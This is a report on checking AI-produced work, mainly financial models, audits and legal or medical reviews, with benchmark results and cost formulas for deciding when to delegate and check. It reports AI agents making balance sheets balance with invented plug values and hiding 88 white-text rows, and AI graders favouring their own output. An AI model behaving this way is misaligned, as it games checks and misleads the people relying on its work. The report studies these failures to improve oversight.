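| Formulas that change from one month or year to the next | One period follows a different rule | Copy the first period's formula across a spare row and compare the results |
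| A balance sheet forced to balance with a "plug", a number inserted to close a gap | The plug hides an error elsewhere | Trace the balancing figure to its source |
| Sales beyond the company's capacity | The company can't make what the model sells | Divide sales by price and compare the result with what the factory can produce |
| Built-in checks that work only in the first year | Later errors go unnoticed | Put a deliberate error in the last year of a copy and see whether the check reports it |

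ICAEW also recommends looking for debts that turn negative by mistake and assets that lose more value than they had. Reviewers should do these checks themselves. Ian Schnoor, who heads the Financial Modeling Institute, describes asking an AI tool to check a model for links to other files. The tool gave the wrong answer and changed it only after he pointed out the links.

### How well AI builds financial models

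ICAEW's *The best and worst GenAIs for spreadsheets* (2025) reports that the best models completed only about two thirds of Simon Thorne's spreadsheet tasks. Schnoor says AI tools first became able to build strong financial models in February 2026, so the ICAEW results are mainly of historical interest.

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test of 25 tasks, each requiring a complete financial model of a real company or deal. Some tasks involved forecasting a company's income, balance sheet and cash flow together. Others involved valuing a company, combining two companies, assessing a loan or analysing a leveraged buyout (a purchase made largely with borrowed money). Finance professionals wrote a detailed scoring guide for each task, with larger deductions for errors that would take longer to correct. They then graded ten of the tasks by hand.

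| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Average time | 18.3 hours | 58 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Models that needed rebuilding from scratch | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 beat the human expert on three of the ten tasks. Its average score was only about six points lower than the expert's, but some of its financial models would have been quicker to rebuild than to repair. Grading took more than two and a half hours per task, even with a scoring guide, which few firms would have for their own work.

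The AI models were good at finding information but weaker at turning it into a working spreadsheet. They linked forecasts to the wrong periods, replaced formulas with fixed numbers and made balance sheets balance by inserting invented values. One agent built about 88 hidden rows with white text to imitate a standard Excel function. The human experts' spreadsheets worked, but some of their forecasts were simplistic, such as those that used a short historical average despite a visible trend.

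*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 18 agents on cases from modelling competitions and a training course. An AI judge scored each workbook for accuracy, for formulas that other people could follow and change, and for format. The best score on easy tasks was 92.4 out of 100, by Anthropic's Claude Code running Fable 5. The best on medium-hard tasks was 72.6, by OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers did not time people on the same tasks.

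Fixed numbers in place of formulas were a common failure here too. In one case, Anthropic's Excel add-in typed in the values for an entire model. The numbers in such workbooks are often correct, so recalculating them reveals no error, but they don't change when a manager tries a different growth rate.

Comparing an answer with the correct one can miss an error. An agent adding up four quarters of earnings chose a range that was off by one quarter, but the quarterly figures were so similar that its answer still matched the expected one. A reviewer could have found the error by changing one quarter's figure sharply and checking whether the right totals changed.

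Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on the kind of models that junior analysts build in investment banks. The company estimates that an expert would need at least five hours to build each one. On 20 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 76.7%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 75.9% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 75.7%. Fable 5.1 took about half an hour per task, at a cost of $15.93. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the test, and Anthropic has replaced Fable 5.1.

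Scores were much lower on tasks in which many steps depended on one another. Fable 5.1 scored 87% on summaries of customer and company data, but 70% on leveraged buyouts and on valuations based on future cash flows. Vals AI explains that buyout and valuation models are long chains of linked calculations, so an early error spreads to later steps, while an error in a summary doesn't affect the rest. The gap was much wider for older AI models. In FAITH, a 2025 test, top models answered 95.6% of simple lookups correctly and almost none of the calculations with several variables.

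When building a workbook from scratch, Fable 5.1 passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of the checks on numbers. A formula passes if it points to the right cells, even if one of those cells contains a wrong figure. A reviewer who reads only the formulas will therefore approve many wrong numbers, which is another reason to trace the inputs first.

These percentages measure partial credit, so a score of 77% does not mean that 77% of the financial models were ready to use. Vals AI warns against taking a high score to mean that the work is finished.

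### Using one model to audit another

A user could ask a second model to look for errors in a finished budget. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested models on a similar task in May 2026, using the accounts of 43 large American companies. Panda changed one figure in some of the accounts and left others unchanged. The models had to say whether each set of accounts was consistent, for example whether assets equaled liabilities plus equity and whether the cash on the balance sheet matched the cash flow statement.

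The main comparison used 43 clean sets and 62 with an error. Nine of the fourteen models wrongly flagged 95–100% of the clean sets. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged every set they saw, so their warnings didn't help distinguish sets with errors from clean ones. The older Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors and raised no false alarms.

That score was perfect partly because many altered figures stood out, having decimals in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded them, Sonnet 4 found 79% of the errors, still with no false alarms. The test included only 43 clean sets, so the model's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%.

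Most of GPT-4.1's false alarms came from lines missing from the simplified accounts. The prompt instructed the models to check whether items added up to their subtotals. GPT-4.1 added Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The accounts had left out the items that made up the difference. Panda used only one prompt for the main comparison, so a prompt that explained the gaps might have produced far fewer false alarms.

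Ordinary code with 15 fixed rules raised no false alarms, but it found only 53% of the errors in the full collection. It caught every mismatch between statements that its rules covered and missed most other errors. With twice as many rules, it found every error but also flagged every error-free set of accounts, because some of the new rules assumed that the accounts were complete.

Checking about a hundred sets of accounts with a model costs between $1 and $5, but following up the false alarms can cost far more. Before relying on a model as an auditor, a user should therefore test it on several budgets known to be correct and on copies with planted errors. A model that finds the planted errors but also flags the correct budgets is no use as a filter.

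AI graders can also be too lenient. In *FrontierFinance*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently gave AI-built financial models higher scores than the human experts did, and it appeared to favour its own work. The detailed scoring guide raised the correlation between its scores and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.62. The judge in *MBABench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with experts on 92% of 408 decisions, but it could compare each workbook with a reference solution, which someone checking a new budget does not have.

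A second model may also repeat the first one's mistake. On one of the easiest tasks in *MBABench*, four agents all overlooked the same offsetting change and gave $1,275 for a company's cash in the second year, when the right figure was $1,375. Fixed rules should therefore check whatever must match exactly, and the auditing model should receive specific questions, such as "Which accounts in last year's ledger have no line in this budget?"

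### Two failures with large numbers

A report on loyalty schemes by the Canadian arm of the accounting firm EY shows how a reviewer can find an error without any outside source. The executive summary (EY, 2025) puts the value of the world's loyalty points above $200 billion and estimates that 30–50% of them go unused, which would make the unused points worth about $60–100 billion. But EY's web article on the same subject, *Reinforce loyalty program safeguards*, gives more than $200 billion as the value of unredeemed points alone. According to International Accounting Bulletin, the report itself also used the figure for both all points and unredeemed points.

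The size of this error, which the press put at $200 billion, depends on which statement is wrong. If the total is right, the second statement overstates the unused points by at least $100 billion. If $200 billion is the unused part, the total must be between $400 billion and $667 billion. Only the original source could show which is right, but GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, found invented citations in the report. EY Canada withdrew the report in May 2026 and, according to Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors*, began reviewing how it came to be published.

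Ghani, an accounting manager writing in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, concludes that an analytical review, which tests whether related figures make sense together, would have caught the contradiction. Here that means reconciliation, the fourth check. In a few minutes, a reviewer could have searched the text for "$200 billion" and compared what the figure referred to in each passage. The same article also shows why tracing matters, because it attributes an estimate of $67 billion in business losses from AI hallucinations to "multiple studies" without naming any, so a reader can't check it.

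The second failure involved an AI tool that an engineer at the US Department of Government Efficiency built to find Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as candidates for cancellation. ProPublica found that at least two dozen of these had been cancelled, but this doesn't show that the wrong values caused the cancellations.

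The first check, tracing inputs, would have caught this error. The federal government publishes the value of its contracts in a database called USAspending, so the tool did not need a language model to extract the values. Ordinary code could have compared every figure with the official record. Even without the database, sorting the list by value would have shown more than a thousand contracts with the same price. Recalculating the total would not have helped, because the contract values themselves were wrong.

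### Testing a forecast for reasonableness

No control total exists for next year's sales. A reviewer can check the arithmetic that leads from the assumptions to the result, but the assumptions may matter far more. A common formula for valuing a business with steadily growing cash flow is

value = C / (r − g)

C is next year's cash flow, r is the discount rate (the yearly return that investors require) and g is the growth rate. With cash flow of £10 million, a discount rate of 8% and growth of 3%, the business is worth £200 million. Raising the discount rate to 9% lowers the value to £167 million. Both calculations are correct, and no software can determine from the formula which rate is right.

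The reviewer can still test the forecast by applying the same method to an earlier year and comparing the result with what happened, or by checking it against physical limits, such as the number of hours the staff can work. The reviewer can also work out how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the decision. If a project remains worthwhile when sales are 30% below forecast, a precise sales figure matters little. If a 3% shortfall would make it unprofitable, someone who knows the market should examine the forecast before the organisation commits any money.

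These tests can expose an unreasonable forecast but can't prove that a reasonable one will come true. The budget should therefore show each forecast as a range, with the reasons for it and the name of the person who chose it. A year later, the organisation can compare the forecasts with the results. If supplies have cost more than the budget allowed in each of the past four years, for example, £45,000 is probably too low again, even if it matches the supplier's quotation.

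## How many errors human reviewers catch

Checks on legal, safety and budget work all depend on a person noticing errors. Organisations seldom know whether their reviewers find nearly all of the errors or hardly any, so the fact that a person reviewed the work doesn't show how good it is. Some studies assume a figure for how many errors reviewers catch. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates checks on US food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that software flags. With AI-only review, 17 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors if reviewers corrected 60% of these errors, and 21 did if they corrected all of them.

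Several qualified reviewers can miss the same error. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a filing that cited nonexistent cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court caught them, and the court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated.

### Spreadsheet inspection as a baseline

People were poor at finding errors long before chatbots existed. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) summarises nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people inspected spreadsheets. On average, they found 60% of the errors.

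Reviewers catch some errors far more often than others. In one study, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60% of the developers caught even the simplest ones, three errors had detection rates below 10%, and nobody found all 14. Another study found that experience with spreadsheets made inspection faster but did not raise the detection rate.

Panko describes omissions as especially dangerous because people rarely notice them. Results vary more in medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites human detection rates for omissions of 50.4% when the reviewer had the source alongside, and 42% to 92% for radiologists.

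### Experiments with AI output

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested people on material with known errors:

- Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, had people with teaching experience check the scores that an AI judge, built on Gemini 3 Flash, gave to teaching videos. The researchers had changed 34 scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They left eight of these out of the analysis as unsuitable, for example because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video, so the results cover 26.
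- Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had law students check whether debt collection cases met seven legal requirements. Some of the students saw recommendations from an assistant built on GPT-4.1.
- *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors.
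- *RadMatch* (2026) had radiologists read reports with up to seven injected errors.

| Study | Reviewers | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 12 experts | 44% of the altered scores | 10% of the sound scores |
| Worledge and colleagues | 66 law students | 84% of the defects with the assistant, 75% without | 6% of the requirements that were met with the assistant, 11% without |
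| ChatGPT-4o trial | 44 doctors | Not counted, but diagnostic scores were 14 points lower with the flawed advice | Not counted |
| *RadMatch* | 4 radiologists | 4.2 errors logged per reading of reports with 5–7 injected errors | 3 errors logged in 32 readings of reports with none |

The percentages for the law students combine the results for all seven requirements and cover defects in the court papers, not mistakes by the assistant. The students also caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. The assistant cut the average time to check one requirement from about 49 seconds to 37.

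The 14-point drop in the doctors' scores is an average over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

Reviewers may do worse in ordinary work than in these experiments, where frequent errors gave participants good reason to become suspicious. About a quarter of the AI scores in the comparison by Dong and colleagues were wrong, as was half of the advice given to one group of doctors.

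Review can also work much better. *For the record*, an article on AI-written medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. Clinicians usually remember the conversation with the patient, which may make errors in such notes easier to spot than errors in unfamiliar research.

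### Why reviewers miss errors

One cause of missed errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the shares were 82.3% and 45.5%.

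Other studies found much less copying from AI. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help were nearly indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. The trial therefore found no sign of copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors caught the chatbot's errors.

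The difficulty of checking may explain part of the difference. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to confirm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work.

Fatigue limits how long people can inspect carefully. Panko reports that software inspectors find far fewer errors after about an hour and should cover no more than about 100 lines of code in that time. A reviewer who works through a long financial model in one afternoon will probably miss more errors in the later sheets.

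The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of medical specialists examining tissue samples, automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though the sample may have been too small to show a difference. Time pressure did seem to make the resulting errors more severe.

Court staff in Los Angeles have an average of four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment and found six with defects serious enough to bar a judgment, but the court had rejected none of the six.

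Rare errors are also a problem because a reviewer who keeps finding nothing has little reason to keep looking hard. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of medical summaries in which 1.47% contained hallucinations, a rate low enough to escape attention in any single summary. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that it checked more when told that errors were more common. The reviewer caught 32% of the faulty drafts when it could look up one figure, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may respond the same way, but the experiment did not test them.

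### Reviewers who reject correct output

Reviewers also reject correct work. Only about a third of the unaided law students' rejections were justified, compared with half for students with the assistant. On one requirement, whether the creditor had asked for more than the original complaint did, students with the assistant were 91% accurate and the assistant alone was 93% accurate, so the students must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

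False alarms matter most when errors are rare. If five of 100 AI scores were wrong, reviewers as accurate as those in Dong and colleagues' study would catch about two of them and reject nine or ten of the 95 correct scores.

### Which remedies help

Adding reviewers is the best-supported way to catch more errors. In an experiment by Panko, individuals found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and teams of three found 83%. According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), almost all of the gain came from the errors that individuals found hardest. The team needs at least three times as many hours to find the additional 20 percentage points. If the three had missed errors independently, they would have found 1 − 0.37³, or about 95%. The shortfall suggests that people tend to miss the same errors.

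Warnings helped in a later trial with 72 doctors, described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice was wrong in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic light for each case based on the judgements of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which part of the warning worked. The warnings require running three more models on every case, and a green light on a wrong answer could make doctors more likely to accept it.

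A general warning may not be enough to make reviewers catch errors. Dong and colleagues told their reviewers "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy", but they still missed more than half of the altered scores.

Highlighted passages mainly save time. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting shortened the work by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries brought no benefit. Their own assistant quoted the passages behind each recommendation. Its users were faster and more accurate, but the study didn't test the effect of the quotations separately.

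Highlighting may also help with omissions, but the evidence is limited. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared medical summaries with their sources and independently marked only 52.2% of the omissions that the software had flagged. The study's main measure counted a displayed flag as a detected omission even if the clinician ignored it, so it doesn't measure how much the flags improved the clinicians' own work.

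The quotations or highlights should come from the source, because a chatbot's explanation of its own answer is a poor substitute. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

As Siddique argues, it is sensible for reviewers of hazard lists to form a view before seeing the chatbot's answer, but the effect on error detection is uncertain. In a 2026 trial summarised in *AI Consilium*, AI help improved doctors' diagnoses whether it served as a first or a second opinion. Dong and colleagues had experts score every video before seeing the AI's scores, and the experts still caught only 44% of the altered ones. Forming a view first also requires the reviewer to do much of the work that the chatbot was supposed to save.

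Checklists are a promising way to catch omissions because reviewers look for specific items instead of asking whether anything is missing. Fox and colleagues tested this on AI reviewers of medical notes. When a model from OpenAI's GPT family judged each note as a whole, the best of eight designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. When the model first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note, it flagged more of the notes with an omission, though still only 24.6%, and fewer of the complete ones (2.7%).

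The evidence for human reviewers is indirect. Worledge and colleagues suggest their checklist may have helped the unaided students, who found more serious defects than the court had. But the students had up to ten minutes per case, so the extra time may explain the difference.

Only indirect evidence supports rotating reviewers. Changing reviewers every hour should limit fatigue, but each new reviewer needs time to understand the document. Rotation makes most sense for long lists of similar items, such as prices.

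### Estimating misses with planted errors

An organisation can measure its own detection rate by planting errors in a copy of a document before review. Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors, and a reviewer who doesn't know where they are finds 14 of them along with nine real ones. The calculation is:

detection rate = 14 / 20 = 70%

real errors = 9 / 0.70 ≈ 13

About four real errors therefore remain. The colleague must keep a list of the planted errors and make sure none reaches the final version.

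The estimate is rough, because finding 14 out of 20 planted errors is consistent with a true detection rate from about 46% to 88%. The document could therefore have contained between 10 and 20 real errors. The method also assumes that the reviewer's nine finds are all errors and that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the reviewer found only 35% of the real errors, the document had about 26, of which 17 remain.

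Planted errors may well be too easy to catch. Panko reports that auditing software caught 27% of planted spreadsheet errors in one study and a far smaller share of developers' own errors in another. The planted set should therefore copy the chatbot's past mistakes and include omissions, such as a deleted hazard or cost.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI system that looks for mistakes in research papers. The system found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. People also confirmed 263 mistakes that it found in 60 published papers. If the system caught 60% of the mistakes in those papers too, they contained about 438 and it missed about 175.

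### Estimating misses with two reviewers

Two reviewers can produce an estimate without planting anything. Suppose they check the same document separately, and the first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with eight in common. The second reviewer found eight of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a detection rate of two thirds. If the second reviewer's 10 errors are two thirds of the total, the total is

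12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together they found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 errors, so about one remains. The estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With six errors in common instead of eight, it would be 20 errors, of which they found 16.

The formula assumes that the reviewers don't confer, that every reported error is real, and that finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other reviewer found it. The last assumption fails when some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose the document also contains five omissions that neither reviewer would notice. The reviewers would still find 12 and 10 errors, with eight in common, and the formula would still estimate a total of 15. The true total would be 20, with six errors remaining instead of one.

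In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. Comparing the systems' reports could not have revealed these seven, which Litvak knew about only from having planted them. A two-reviewer estimate of the number of errors is therefore best read as a minimum.

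### Keeping a verification log

These estimates become more useful when an organisation collects them over time. Each entry in a verification log should give the date, the type of task, the model and version, the number of claims checked, the errors found, the false alarms and the time spent. The log should include checks that found no errors, because nobody can calculate an error rate without them. It should also include errors that the reviewer missed and a client or colleague found later.

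A quarter's entries, made up for illustration, might add up to this:

| Task | Claims checked | Real errors found | Planted errors found | Estimated error rate before review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices copied from suppliers' lists | 600 | 3 | 18 of 20 | 0.6% | 10 |
| Summaries of court decisions | 200 | 14 | 12 of 20 | 12% | 50 |

Dividing the number of real errors found by the detection rate for planted errors gives an estimate of the total number of real errors. In the summaries, reviewers found 14 real errors and caught 60% of the planted ones, so the estimated total is about 23 (14 / 0.60), or 12% of the claims. By this estimate, reviewers missed about nine.

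The log can help managers who trust the chatbot too much or too little. A manager who trusts the summaries because they read well would learn that the summaries need a second reader. If one embarrassing price has made a manager distrust the chatbot, the log could show that such errors are rare, and the manager could have staff check only a sample of the cheaper items. The count should start again when the supplier changes the model.

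The time column can also reveal that a review never took place. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends random audits of officials who approve AI recommendations, partly to catch people who approve them faster than anyone could check them. If someone approved a 40-page risk assessment in three minutes, the organisation should treat it as unreviewed.

Reviewers can learn from their own entries in an error log. Panko argues that people overrate their checking because they remember the errors they fix and never learn how many they missed. He says programmers who keep detailed records of their mistakes are typically shocked by the results. Managers should use the log to decide how to check, not to punish low scores, since a reviewer who fears blame has a reason to leave errors out.

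## Calculating when checking costs more than delegation saves

A verification log supplies error rates, detection rates and checking times, and a short calculation turns them into a decision. Add up the cost of producing the draft, checking it, repairing the errors found and bearing the errors missed. Delegation pays if the total is less than the cost of doing the work oneself, one's own mistakes included. In symbols, delegate when

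G + V + p·d·R + p(1 − d)·L < H + q·L

Suppose a lawyer whose time costs $300 an hour (an invented figure) needs a memo on whether a client can end a lease early.

| Symbol | Meaning | Legal memo |
|---|---|---|
| G | Cost of generating the draft, including writing the prompt | $20 |
| V | Cost of checking it | $600 (2 hours) |
| R | Cost of repairing an error found | $300 |
| H | Cost of doing the work oneself | $1,800 (6 hours) |
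| L | Loss from a material error that nobody catches | $20,000 |
| p | Chance of a material error in the chatbot's draft | 30% |
| q | Chance of a material error in the lawyer's own memo | 2% |
| d | Detection rate of the check | 90% |

Delegating costs $20 + $600 + $81 + $600 = $1,301. Writing the memo by hand costs $1,800 + $400 = $2,200, so delegating saves $899. Using the draft unchecked would cost $6,020.

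The result depends heavily on the detection rate. At 60%, about the average in the spreadsheet experiments, delegating costs $3,074 and the lawyer should write the memo. The break-even detection rate is

d = (G + V + (p − q)·L − H) / (p·(L − R))

which comes to about 75%. If the detection rate stays at 90%, the lawyer can spend up to about five hours checking before delegation stops paying.

Whether delegation saves money also depends on how much a missed error would cost. A checked draft still contains a material error 3% of the time, compared with 2% for the lawyer's own memo. Delegation saves $1,099 in work but raises the chance of a material error by one percentage point, so it stops saving money when a missed error costs more than $1,099 / 0.01, or about $110,000. *Counting the Bandages* calls this figure the break-even defect cost and calculates it in minutes rather than dollars.

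In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied a simpler version of the rule to measured times. They put the average time for an expert to do a professional task at 404 minutes and the time to review a model's attempt at 109. They assumed that the expert would redo the whole task unless the model's version was better than a human's. On that assumption, trying GPT-5 once made the work 1.12 times as fast, while trying GPT-4o once made it slower. Their version of the rule assumes perfect detection, repairs that take as long as starting again, and no losses from missed errors.

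### A letter, a safety procedure and a budget

The same rule gives different answers for different kinds of work. These figures are also invented.

| | Routine letter | Safety procedure | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating (G) | $1 | $20 | $10 |
| Checking (V) | $10 | $800 | $300 |
| Repair (R) | $10 | $200 | $100 |
| Doing it by hand (H) | $40 | $1,200 | $1,000 |
| Loss from a missed error (L) | $100 | $500,000 | $10,000 |
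| Chatbot's error rate (p) | 5% | 30% | 40% |
| Person's error rate (q) | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Detection rate (d) | 80% | 70% | 85% |
| **Total by hand** | $42 | $26,200 | $2,000 |
| **Total with a checked draft** | $12 | $45,862 | $944 |
| **Total with an unchecked draft** | $6 | $150,020 | $4,010 |

Checking the letter costs $10 and prevents an average loss of $3.60, so it isn't worthwhile. Checking would be worthwhile if a mistake cost more than $260, as it might in a letter that quotes a price or a deadline.

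For the safety procedure, the cost of labour hardly matters. When L is this large, the rule reduces to asking whether a checked draft contains fewer material errors than the person's own work:

p(1 − d) < q

Here the checked draft has a 9% chance of a material error, and the person's own procedure has a 5% chance. Delegation would make sense only if the check found at least 83% of the errors. A better plan is for the competent person to write the procedure and then ask the chatbot to look for gaps. If that adds $220 of work and finds half of the person's errors, the total cost falls to $13,925.

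The budget is the clearest case for delegating and checking, but the comparison favors the chatbot because nobody checks the budget written by hand. If a colleague gave that budget the same $300 check, with the same detection rate, the total cost of doing it by hand would fall from $2,000 to about $1,459. Delegating would still cost less, but the saving would be half as large. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their comparison, which leaves out the time supervisors spend reviewing human work.

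### False alarms, failed repairs and set-up costs

The $600 cost of checking the memo is based on the lawyer raising no false alarms. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, at a cost of $50, 18 of them would use up the $899 saving. A sensitive checking tool could realistically raise that many on a long document.

Reviewers may also find an error but fail to correct it properly. In the simulation of food benefit payments in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, failed corrections still take review time, and the software never flags some types of error, however well it detects others. The detection rate in the rule should therefore be the share of all material errors that the review both finds and corrects. If the lawyer finds 90% of the errors but repairs only 80% of those correctly, the effective rate is 72%. The memo then costs $2,381, and delegation no longer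 saves money.

A firm should divide set-up costs, such as training staff and testing the chatbot on old memos, among the tasks that benefit. A set-up that costs $5,000 and saves $899 a memo pays for itself on the sixth memo. If the supplier replaces the model after four memos and the firm has to repeat the set-up, the firm never recovers the full cost of the first one.

### When to stop checking

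A reviewer should stop checking when another hour would cost more than the loss it is likely to prevent, which is p × (the rise in the detection rate) × (L − R).

To estimate how detection rises with time, *Counting the Bandages* borrows a formula from search theory, which the US Navy's analysts developed in the 1940s:

detection rate after t hours = 1 − e^(−t/κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. A detection rate of 90% after two hours implies a κ of about 52 minutes. For the memo, this gives:

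| Hour of checking | Detection rate by its end | Loss prevented in that hour | Total cost of the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 68% | $4,041 | $2,279 |
| Second | 90% | $1,278 | $1,301 |
| Third | 97% | $404 | $1,197 |
| Fourth | 99% | $128 | $1,369 |

The third hour prevents more than its $300 cost and the fourth does not. The exact optimum is about two hours and 43 minutes, which leaves a 1.3% chance of a material error. This is also the error rate below which checking isn't worth starting:

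threshold = κ × hourly cost / (L − R)

Under the formula, if the chatbot's error rate halved to 15%, the lawyer should check for 36 minutes less, and the finished memo would still have a 1.3% chance of error. As long as checking is worthwhile, a more accurate chatbot saves time but doesn't make the finished memo more accurate. Making errors quicker to find improves the memo's accuracy because it lowers the threshold.

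If the chatbot's error rate fell below 1.3%, the lawyer could skip the check. But to be 95% confident that the rate was that low, the lawyer would first have to check about 225 memos in a row without finding a material error.

Trusting the chatbot too much costs more than trusting it too little. If the true error rate is 30%, a lawyer who thinks it is 10% checks too briefly and loses an average of $235 a memo, while one who thinks it is 90% checks for too long and loses $113.

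*Counting the Bandages* tested how excessive trust affected an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that checked company figures in short briefs. The prompt said that each look-up took three minutes and each missed error lost ten hours. When the reviewer was told that 3% of drafts had an error, although 30% did, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the 40. When it knew the true rate, it let none through. Excessive trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. The result is weak evidence about people, because the reviewer was following time values written into its prompt, but it shows that counting only checking time can be misleading.

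The formula also assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find every error, which is unrealistic for omissions. Rereading a memo for a fourth hour won't reveal a case that neither the chatbot nor the lawyer knows about, but twenty minutes with a colleague might. When one kind of check stops finding errors, the reviewer should consider a different kind before stopping.

### Why the best choice can change suddenly

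So far, the person who decides how much to check also bears the losses. In most organisations, an employee decides and the employer bears most of them. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model an employee who chooses what share of the work to delegate, D, and how much effort to spend checking it, s. The chance of a correct result is

success = (1 − D)·w + D·a + D(1 − a)·φ(s)·w

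Here w and a are the chances that the worker and the AI get the task right, and φ(s) is the detection rate. The terms cover work done by hand, AI output that is right the first time, and AI errors that the worker catches and then redoes correctly. The cost is

cost = (1 − D)·C_w + D·[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − a)·φ(s)·C_w]

where C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, C_a of running the AI and C_v(s) of checking. In this model, correcting an error costs as much as doing the whole task.

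Checking has diminishing returns because the first few minutes catch the obvious errors, while finding the rest may require recalculation or a specialist. Beyond some point, more checking isn't worthwhile, and it may be best not to check at all.

For a fixed amount of checking, each additional share of delegated work brings the worker the same gain or the same loss, so the worker should delegate everything or nothing. The remaining options are to do the work manually, delegate it and check the output, or delegate it without checking. A tiny change in ability can change which option is best.

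Huang and colleagues give an example in which the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, and bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. By their formulas, a fast worker with a checking ability of 0.35 does everything by hand. At 0.36, the same worker delegates everything and puts in about three quarters of the maximum checking effort. The employer's payoff drops from 7.2 to about 7.0, even though the worker is better at checking.

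The conflict is sharper for people who check poorly. These payoffs use the same example and a checking ability of 0.1:

| Worker | AI's success rate | Worker's payoff, by hand / unchecked | Employer's payoff, by hand / unchecked | Worker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 65% | 2.5 / 3.1 | 6.9 / 4.9 | Delegate unchecked |
| Fast | 65% | 3.5 / 3.1 | 7.2 / 4.9 | Work by hand |
| Fast | 70% | 3.5 / 3.8 | 7.2 / 6.2 | Delegate unchecked |

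The slow worker delegates because saving effort matters more to that worker than avoiding the extra failures. The employer loses two points. The worker knows how often the AI fails, so the choice does not reflect laziness or misplaced trust.

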